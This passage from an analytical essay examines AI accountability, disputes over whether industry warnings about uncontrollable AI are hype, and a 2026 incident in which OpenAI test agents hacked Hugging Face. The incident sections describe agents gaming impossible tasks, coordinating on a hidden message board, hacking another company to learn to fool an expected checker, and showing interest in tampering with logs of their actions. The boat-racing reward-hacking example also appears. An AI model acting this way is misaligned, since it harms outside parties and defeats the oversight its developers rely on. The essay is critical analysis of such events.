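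California's legislators seem to have had no trouble describing AI systems as autonomous to some degree while making it easier to sue the companies behind them. Their definition of AI allows for systems that vary in their "level of autonomy". Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, also described AI as acting on its own in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), warning of cases where "AI has coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". An ethics critic might have asked her to name the companies in that sentence.

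Whether a victim gets paid depends more on the rule a court applies than on what the company calls its product. Under negligence, the victim must show that the company was careless, so it can matter that nobody saw the harm coming. Under strict liability, as the European Parliament described it in 2017, the victim only has to prove the damage and show that the robot's harmful behaviour caused it. The company would then owe the same amount whether it called its product a tool or an alien. AB 316 only removes one defence and leaves California's existing rules on fault in place.

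A harder question for the courts may be which company should pay. National Magazine describes a hypothetical airline that buys its chatbot from an AI developer and brings the developer into the case when something goes wrong. At the time of Moffatt's case, no Canadian court had decided whether a developer owes any duty to a passenger who never bought anything from it. The developer would probably answer that the airline had trained the chatbot badly. Kirsten Thompson, a technology lawyer, compares this to an employer and a staffing agency blaming each other for a bad temp. Under AB 316, the airline and the developer could still blame each other, but neither could defend itself by saying the chatbot acted on its own.

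## Company warnings about uncontrollable AI and the charge of hype

Air Canada tried to distance itself from its own chatbot, but the companies that build the most advanced models warn the public that they may lose control of what they sell. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023).

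Critics who call these warnings hype mean that the warnings attract investors, help companies get rules that suit them, or distract people from the harm AI already does. The people who make these accusations don't always agree with each other, as three disputes since 2023 show.

### A letter asking for a pause

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it within days, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The signatories ask whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (reprinted in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023).

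The letter cited the stochastic parrots paper. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, arguing that the harms of AI follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" lead readers to credit the software with decisions that people made. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products produce.

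They agreed with the letter that "unelected tech leaders" shouldn't make such decisions, but they didn't want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to make them either. They wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, such as gig workers, artists whose work had been taken by companies, and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output.

Gebru and colleagues' complaint about accountability isn't quite fair to the letter. Its signatories wrote of nonhuman minds, but they treated the builders as responsible by asking them to stop building such minds. The two groups disagreed mainly about whether companies should answer for products already in use, as Gebru and colleagues argued, or for products that didn't exist yet.

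The critics had better grounds for questioning who stood to gain. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply with three others, said the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Musk had also registered a new AI company that same month, which he announced in July, and a pause for the leading companies would have helped it catch up. But Bengio had no such company, and Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI would have had to pause, didn't sign.

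### Clark's creature and Sacks's reply

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic, gave a speech at a conference in Berkeley in October 2025. In the published version, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Clark recalls seeing creatures in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, we turn on the light and the creatures are real. He calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and warns that some people are spending a lot of money to persuade everyone that it is just a tool.

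Few company leaders have described AI as alien so plainly. But Clark added that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. It requires only that something complicated, which nobody can fully explain or predict, happens inside these systems.

Clark's most vivid example doesn't support the word "mysterious" very well. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, wrote about a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The boat drove in circles, bounced off walls and caught fire to hit the same high-scoring barrel again and again instead of finishing the race. Clark says it was "willing" to do this to reach its goal. But the goal was the score because the researchers had rewarded the program for points, not for finishing. Once you know that, the boat looks a lot like the pile of clothes. The example does show that a simple mistake in a reward can surprise its designers,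 and a reward for being "helpful" is much harder to get right than one for winning a race.

Clark asked for more scrutiny of AI companies and didn't use the creature to excuse his own. He ended by urging the public to force them to share data on jobs, monitor for harm to children and users' mental health, and publish details about misaligned systems. Gebru and colleagues had also asked for legally required disclosure, but of different information.

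David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X. According to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks used the term to claim that Anthropic was scaring states into passing rules that would burden its smaller rivals.

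Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also rejected the accusation and that LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company. As a venture capitalist, the accuser also had a financial interest in start-ups.

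### September 2026

The dispute returned on a much larger scale when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that others had already said much the same. Coxon's warning, however, made the front page of the Wall Street Journal.

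Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress or kill other people.

A few days later, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, which Coxon had left, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet by infecting its computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek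 a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little about the dangers from them, and he compared studying those models to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria.

Whatever their faults, the newer warnings from Coxon and Amodei did discuss the companies building AI, unlike Clark's speech, which had been about a creature. Coxon's post was about companies, and Amodei wrote of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". In 2023 Gebru and colleagues had called the same race "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive".

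The news site Zeteo published two essays on the warnings that week. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) repeats the warning from his book with Yudkowsky that smarter-than-human AI built with anything like current techniques would most likely kill everyone. He adds that a weaker view, that the chance of extinction is at least 10 per cent, has become mainstream among AI researchers. He asks why the companies don't just stop if they are so worried.

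The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx took the other side the next day. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues that stories about escaping agents and the end of civilisation bring companies press coverage and impress investors. Marx thinks a machine that turns on its creators sounds like science fiction, and that the industry shouldn't be trusted on where its technology is going. The greater threat, according to Marx, is environmental and comes from the companies themselves.

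Marx and Soares both distrust AI companies, although Zeteo presented their essays as opposite sides. Marx thinks the companies exaggerate the danger, while Soares thinks they understate it and proceed anyway. Marx's point about untrustworthy narrators is a good reason to discount what a chief executive says, but it has much less force against Soares, who runs a nonprofit and wants the companies to stop building AI systems he considers dangerous.

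### Do the warnings attract investors?

Brian Merchant made this accusation against OpenAI in the Los Angeles Times. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes his argument that frightening customers is no problem "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises".

The timing of Anthropic's warnings gives critics some support. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public on 1 June 2026, a few weeks after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Three days later, its research institute published a paper making the case for pausing AI. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing".

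The same paper reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that a typical engineer shipped about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures are evidence that AI is starting to speed up its own development, which is what the paper was warning about. They are also good advertising for Anthropic, as is a policy essay from that month in which Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". The newsletter Newcomer described the cynical reading, that every company wants a model so powerful it could threaten global security.

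Outsiders can check some of these claims. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?". It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. The warning was therefore partly right, and it might reasonably have impressed a customer.

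It is much harder to show that warnings raise a company's value. Fortune reported that by November Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, about 45 per cent more than in the spring. But investors had more obvious reasons to value the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions two profitable quarters in a row, a lead over OpenAI and a claim that the potential market was worth more than $30 trillion. Another Fortune headline described the November valuation as lower than expected. Around the time Amodei's essay appeared, Altman also said that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public right then, which would be an odd decision if fear raised share prices so much.

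Coxon's account is some evidence that the warnings are not marketing. In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and said that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. If the warnings were marketing, you would expect executives to sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon is only one witness, but he had worked at both companies and was attacking them.

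A warning can also help a company when it comes from the company's critics. Techdirt recalls Joseph Bernstein's argument that alarm about disinformation on Facebook supported Facebook's pitch to advertisers, since a platform that can swing elections can presumably sell products too. Nobody concludes from this that the critics were trying to help Facebook. So we can infer little about why someone gave a warning from the fact that it makes a product look impressive.

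### Which rules did the companies want?

Sacks and Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, both accuse AI companies of using fear to get the rules they want, but the two critics have opposite rules in mind. Sacks thinks Anthropic's warnings produce too much regulation. Stoller (2026) argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that executives have "engineered a slow-motion panic" and that the real danger is letting them decide how they are governed. These accusations can be tested by comparing what companies said with what they did about particular laws.

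OpenAI's record is less consistent. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

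Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened SB 1047, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his own company. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, SB 53, which became law that September and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

None of this fits Sacks's accusation well. SB 1047 left out cheaper models, and the heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so neither seems likely to crush start-ups. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to go easier on smaller companies. Some suspicion is still reasonable, because a law can suit a large company by requiring what it already does, and Anthropic was publishing safety plans before SB 53.

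Stoller's version fits better, because most of the large companies fought the bill with real penalties, and the one that warned loudest gave it lukewarm support. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a related criticism while taking the danger seriously. Amodei expected powerful AI within a year or two, yet he wanted transparency laws first and binding rules later. California had taken nearly three years after ChatGPT's release to pass even SB 53. The article argues that if Amodei believed his own forecast, he should have asked for much more.

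Critics can also point to Amodei's September plan, in which he wrote that companies could gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An agreement among the leading companies to slow down together would protect each of them from competition by the others, and competition law forbids such agreements in most industries. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Karpf agreed with him that the race was dangerous, but objected to letting the company that was winning it set the pace. He also noted that Altman and Musk had responded favourably.

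On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stoller had published his essay less than three weeks earlier, and he was right on this point. But fear probably didn't produce such light rules, because a White House that wanted companies to project optimism was unlikely to impose strict ones anyway.

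In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. This brings his requests closer to his warnings. He also places responsibility on AI's makers, as critics want, writing that its risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". He still thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. The best test of his sincerity will be whether Anthropic supports a bill with these rules once someone writes one that would cost the company money.

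### Do they distract people from present harms?

Gebru and colleagues wrote in 2023 that imagined digital minds draw attention away from the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. Seymour repeated the charge in Jacobin in 2026. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking, and decided to keep calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have found another way to avoid regulation, which is to flood the debate with future risks.

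Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such talk distracts the public. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, appeared in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how much participants worried about different dangers.

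Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more than extinction. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction leaves less for immediate harms. Epstein and colleagues' first experiment had raised a similar doubt about blame.

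The experiments don't cover everything critics mean by distraction. Although somebody who reads a few headlines can easily worry about two things at once, legislatures have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited space on the front page. Coxon's resignation made the front page of the Wall Street Journal, and Stoller puts the views of his post at more than 110 million. No data worker's complaint has had anything like that audience. Without the resignation, though, the space would probably have gone to another business story rather than to the workers. Researchers could test for this kind of distraction by checking whether hearings and articles about present harms become rarer when warnings of extinction increase.

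The cigarette comparison is also weak, as Kayser-Bril partly admits, because tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous. An industry that wants to avoid regulation takes a considerable risk by announcing that its product might kill everybody, since legislators may believe the warning and respond with regulation.

### People with less to gain

The companies' interest in warning about uncontrollable AI doesn't affect whether the danger is real, but it is a reason to look for evidence from somebody else, and there is some. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google when he signed the May 2023 statement. Bengio, who signed the pause letter, is an academic. Coxon quit his job at Anthropic before a share sale that Stoller expected to make many of Coxon's colleagues rich, though Coxon may have kept shares he had already earned.

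Soares has a different kind of interest, since he sells a book on the subject and his institute depends on donations. But he seems to live by what he says. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he stopped saving for retirement because he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. This is good evidence that he is sincere, though it has no bearing on whether he is right.

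Soares uses AI companies' warnings about their own technology to argue against building it. In an interview with The Great Simplification (2025), he imagined engineers who warn that an aeroplane has no landing gear. The people building it agree, but say they will make the landing gear during the flight and have an 80 per cent chance of success. The comparison works because even the builders' reassurance would stop anyone from boarding. If Marx is right that companies exaggerate, the builders' admission counts for less, and passengers would have to judge the outside engineers' argument by itself. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Soares said he wants the United States, China and other countries to stop superintelligence together, a goal that is hard to explain as advertising because it would mean banning the product.

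### The warnings in court

In October 2026, Atal Ahmadzai argued in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* that the industry's alarm shields companies from accountability by treating a flawed design as though it were an unpredictable person. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits tried to use that alarm against the companies. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" that the case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

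Courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, so future opponents could quote a chief executive's warnings of catastrophe in court. The warnings would also weaken the foreseeability defence that California's AB 316 leaves open. The defendants could reply that they were describing a risk they are working to reduce, and that a risk isn't yet an injury. They could hardly say the warnings were only marketing, because that would concede what Marx and Stoller have argued and might itself look like an unfair business practice.

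The nonprofits need the court to take the executives' warnings seriously, but not to decide whether AI is a creature or a tool. For three years, many critics of hype have advised people against taking these warnings seriously.

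## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the word "rogue"

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for millions of developers. By the next day, headlines called the agents "rogue". Critics had warned for years that such wording helps companies escape blame. This incident is probably the best chance so far to test that claim, because OpenAI and outside investigators have published so much about who did what.

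### The warnings OpenAI saw

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent had to exploit to obtain a secret code. The company had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Many of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended, and agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat.

The agents were supposed to work separately. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had shared a hidden message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that people can't fully trust. About 700 of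 the agents on the board took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company had never planned to release.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the attack. The dates below up to 20 July come from OpenAI's technical report, and the later ones come from *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026).

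| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents going online without permission | Did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | Advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server, which had crashed the night before | Took the server offline, fixed the problems they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July |
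| 19 July | Suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own network | Linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day, shut down the research models on 23 July and found a last copy still running on 29 July |

The decision to resume on 7 July matters most, because the tests that followed led to the attack. OpenAI said the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board then, but its responders had identified one ten days earlier. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

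### Philip, Alexander and the message board

The two main reports on the incident came to nearly 130 pages. On 29 August Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster with a large following in Silicon Valley, retold them in what he called plain English. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three "secret AI civilizations" inside OpenAI. The first ended when the company took down the crashed server, the second attacked Hugging Face, and the third took over part of OpenAI's own systems. He calls the agent that founded the second civilization its Philip of Macedon, and that agent's successor Alexander the Great. In his account, other agents became "giddy with excitement" when they found each other and joined what Patel calls a conspiracy, and some "died" for the good of the group.

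Patel's description is nearly the opposite of calling AI alien, since it makes the agents so human that they have counterparts in ancient Greece. Critics attacked it both for anthropomorphizing the agents and for describing them as autonomous.

They began within a day, according to *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026). Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called the essay "dangerously misleading". He went through it phrase by phrase, denying that agents feel, want, assume or die. He argued that such language distracts people from OpenAI's lax testing and leads them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did. He also feared that it would encourage calls for AI rights. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reprinted the core of Seth's argument and endorsed it in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus,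 2026).

Other critics cared more about the company than about consciousness. The economist Christian Catalini wrote that anthropomorphism directs attention to the wrong problem and solution, and advised people to "follow the money". Jared Kubin, a hedge fund investor, laughed at the idea that programs writing text files to a shared drive amounted to a civilization, and asked, "WHERE ARE THE HUMANS". Robert Hart of The Verge also objected. AInauten's short summary of the argument, *The rise of AI 'civilizations' and the fall of corporate responsibility*, warns that word choices can shift responsibility for a huge security incident from a company to its AI.

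The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson borrowed the term "unspeak" from the writer Steven Poole for words that build an argument into a description, such as "collateral damage". In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, she argues that "civilization" does the same, because it makes readers imagine motives and a society before anyone has shown that either exists. She also objects to calling AI companies "labs", which makes businesses raising billions of dollars sound like scientific institutes.

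The charge that Patel distracts readers from OpenAI's failures is only partly fair. He calls AI training "kinda sloppy", explains that OpenAI accidentally gave agents impossible tasks, and writes that the company seems to have "gotten lazy" about checking for cheats. But his opening is less accurate. It describes humans as "more or less in the dark" about the scope of the conspiracy, although OpenAI's responders had found a message board in June.

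Patel's main metaphor does obscure OpenAI's probable role, though. He writes that each civilization re-emerged from the ashes of the one before, as if something had survived, but the link between the first message board and the second was probably OpenAI's training. The research model was still in training while the first board was running, and using the board helped agents score higher, so training would have strengthened the habit. OpenAI also found cases in which models were rewarded after using methods it hadn't intended, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. When the company tested the model in July, the model's agents had a new board running about a day after the restart. Patel explains most of this himself, but journalists mostly quoted what he wrote about the Macedonians.

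### A check that didn't exist

In an addendum that Olson quotes, Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding "the language of intention, motivation and collaboration" when behaviour is hard to understand without it.

The attack itself gives him a good argument. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks. According to Patel, OpenAI's scoring program only checked whether the code was right, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that a second checker would review the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this second checker.

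Seth compares agents to water finding its way down a slope, but water responds only to obstacles that exist. To explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, you have to mention a check that they wrongly expected, and "believed" is the obvious word for that. Wijk and colleagues use it throughout. OpenAI's much drier report describes an agent that "reasoned" that another agent might have a file and "realized" that the two could communicate. Applying Seth's list of forbidden words consistently would mean rewriting much of OpenAI's account.

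Seth is also mistaken when he writes that agents do what their code tells them to do. Wright (2026), in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, similarly contrasts Patel's story with bots that operate "mindlessly according to the dictates of their code". Nobody programmed the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their behaviour came from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and the written instructions for the test ruled out cheating.

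His argument about feelings is much stronger. Nothing in the explanation of the attack requires an agent to be giddy or afraid of death. One agent did write "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", but a model that has learned from human writing might well produce that sentence whether or not it felt anything. Shalizi and Farrell (2026) describe this in their title, *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. The description improves on Shalizi's earlier comparison of language models to library catalogues because it allows for agents that act and do damage. They include Patel among the enthusiasts who expect AI to become a kind of god.

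The fullest defence of human-like language came from a software engineer, Goedecke (2026), who argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that it predicts behaviour better than the alternatives. Agents took on tasks that helped the group more than themselves, divided into planners and workers, and sometimes argued or refused to cooperate. Someone who thinks of agents as roughly human-like would expect most of this, while someone who thinks of them as ordinary programs would need a new explanation for each behaviour. He compares it to saying that a chess program made a move because it was trying to protect its king, which is more useful than describing the arithmetic and doesn't imply that the program is conscious.

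But the human comparison also fails in places. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. The same agents showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, although anyone with the full record could read that too. A human forger would usually hide any written account of the forgery. In this case, readers would have benefited from hearing that the agents were strange, and "alien" might have been a better word than "Philip".

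### Did the agents go rogue?

Experts disagreed from the first day about the word "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward denies that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits if it means the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, not that the model had developed malicious goals. He points out that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

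The agents' reasoning, which the outside investigators published a month later, supports Hobbhahn's view. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group, so "It did what it was asked" is a poor description of their behaviour. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active at the height of the attack quickly took part.

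Hobbhahn also held OpenAI responsible. He said that anyone who builds AI has to "be able to contain it." For him, saying that the agents went rogue is part of the complaint against the company, much as "the brakes failed" is part of a complaint against a carmaker.

Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, saw the word "rogue" as an excuse. He told Straight Arrow News, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that instead of admitting to a botched experiment, the companies were saying "it's not us to blame, it's the model". The headline of The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) gives the same impression. But the word seems to have come largely from journalists, and OpenAI's technical report mostly uses less dramatic terms such as "unexpected" and "unintended".

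The grammar of that report is better evidence for the critics than the word "rogue". In the headings about the intrusion, agents are the ones who act, and they compromise, exploit and gain access. In the headings about the response, it is OpenAI that acts, and the company detects, investigates, hardens and strengthens. For the most important human decision in the whole story, the report has the sentence "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7", as though the tests had restarted by themselves. (The report isn't always so coy. It does record that on-call staff advised in June that the test didn't need to stop.)

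OpenAI later changed how it described the problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a web page updated in September, OpenAI explains that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" but then concluded that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. The first description suggests that the company had been careless about security, while the second draws attention to the models. A critic could reasonably find the change convenient. But researchers who worry about losing control of AI had wanted OpenAI to admit that its models were misaligned, and the new description doesn't clear the company, because OpenAI trained those models.

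### "AI denialism"

Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, posted about the incident on Bluesky in late July and got a great deal of abuse in reply. Some people told him the attack was a marketing stunt. Others insisted that there was nothing to worry about because agents have no intentions, or that the model had only copied hacker stories from its training data. In his Platformer article *A big week for AI denialism*, Newton treats all three claims as ways to stop thinking about AI. He also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

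Newton once saw value in resisting human-like language, because attributing intentions to a model might absolve the people who built it. He now thinks companies are responsible for their models but don't fully control them. The attack showed both, since OpenAI hardly supervised its models for several days, and they hacked another business though no one had programmed them to.

This is a sensible position, but "denialism" is an unfair label for some of the people who object to the wording. Seth, writing a month later, agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and wanted much better testing. Olson wrote, "The danger is real, but the failures were human." Newton's comparison to people who deny that the climate is warming doesn't fit either of them. His column is more convincing against the people who called the attack a stunt, because it is hard to see how OpenAI gained from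 an attack that forced it to pause some of its work and delay a new model.

Risk-focused researchers criticized OpenAI just as harshly. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the company's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. It also argues that OpenAI wrongly regards its problem as mostly prosaic. An ethics critic would reject that argument but would probably also want to know what the employees were thinking.

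Readers of the METR and Redwood investigation made similar demands. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version, criticised OpenAI for the restrictive terms it had set. The commenter suggested that the law should force companies to accept investigators after serious incidents, with a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Another commenter asked for the name of an agent that had called the attack malicious and refused to join, so that people could honour it. Seth would presumably object strongly to honouring an agent, but the wish to do so doesn't seem to have softened the forum's criticism of OpenAI.

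### What the outside investigators could look at

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their assignment left out the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. They took no payment and spent a total of six days at OpenAI, where they received more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but they reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted in the text.

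As a result, the most detailed independent account of the incident begins on the day OpenAI restarted the tests and is almost entirely about what the agents did next. It charts who joined the message board and when, but has no comparable record of who approved the restart. This agreement on scope probably did more than the word "rogue" to move attention from the company to the machines, if anything did. Similarly, secrecy agreements hid the data workers in Kenya more reliably than any description of AI could.

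METR admitted that it had worried about whether companies would invite it to investigate again, and that this had influenced some judgements during drafting, though it stood by its main findings. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society draws attention to this in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026). He wants outside evaluators to be able to examine company decisions, and their access to be protected when their conclusions are unwelcome.

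### Model hazards and delegated discretion

In November, Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar criticized the word "rogue" in an article and a longer report published by Princeton University. They propose treating the incident as a case of "AI model hazards", which they define as conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. They count 64 days between OpenAI's first warning in May and the discovery of the last running copy in July.

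Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues warn that inquiries focused on the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". An official who begins by asking why the model behaved so strangely will end up debating new technology that OpenAI understands far better. The company can then argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, which is a useful defence against a charge of negligence. If the official instead begins with the restart of 7 July, they can ask for ordinary evidence, such as who saw the alerts and who signed off.

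This is good advice, but the article overstates parts of the case for it. It links the figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the alert of 27 June, but the outside investigators counted those on a later board, which started on 8 July. The staff who let the June test continue were looking at an earlier board, so their decision may have been less reckless than the article suggests. The article also describes a model's outputs as "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". People at OpenAI decided to train a persistent model, switch off safeguards and resume the tests, but nobody there decided to attack Hugging Face.

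Singh has a better term for this, "delegated discretion", which he and Samir Passi use for the freedom a company gives an agent to choose how to carry out a task. OpenAI gave its agents a lot of this discretion, and they used it to go beyond what the company had authorised. Singh accepts that nobody may have anticipated the route they took, but he still holds the company responsible because whoever gives out discretion has to maintain its limits.

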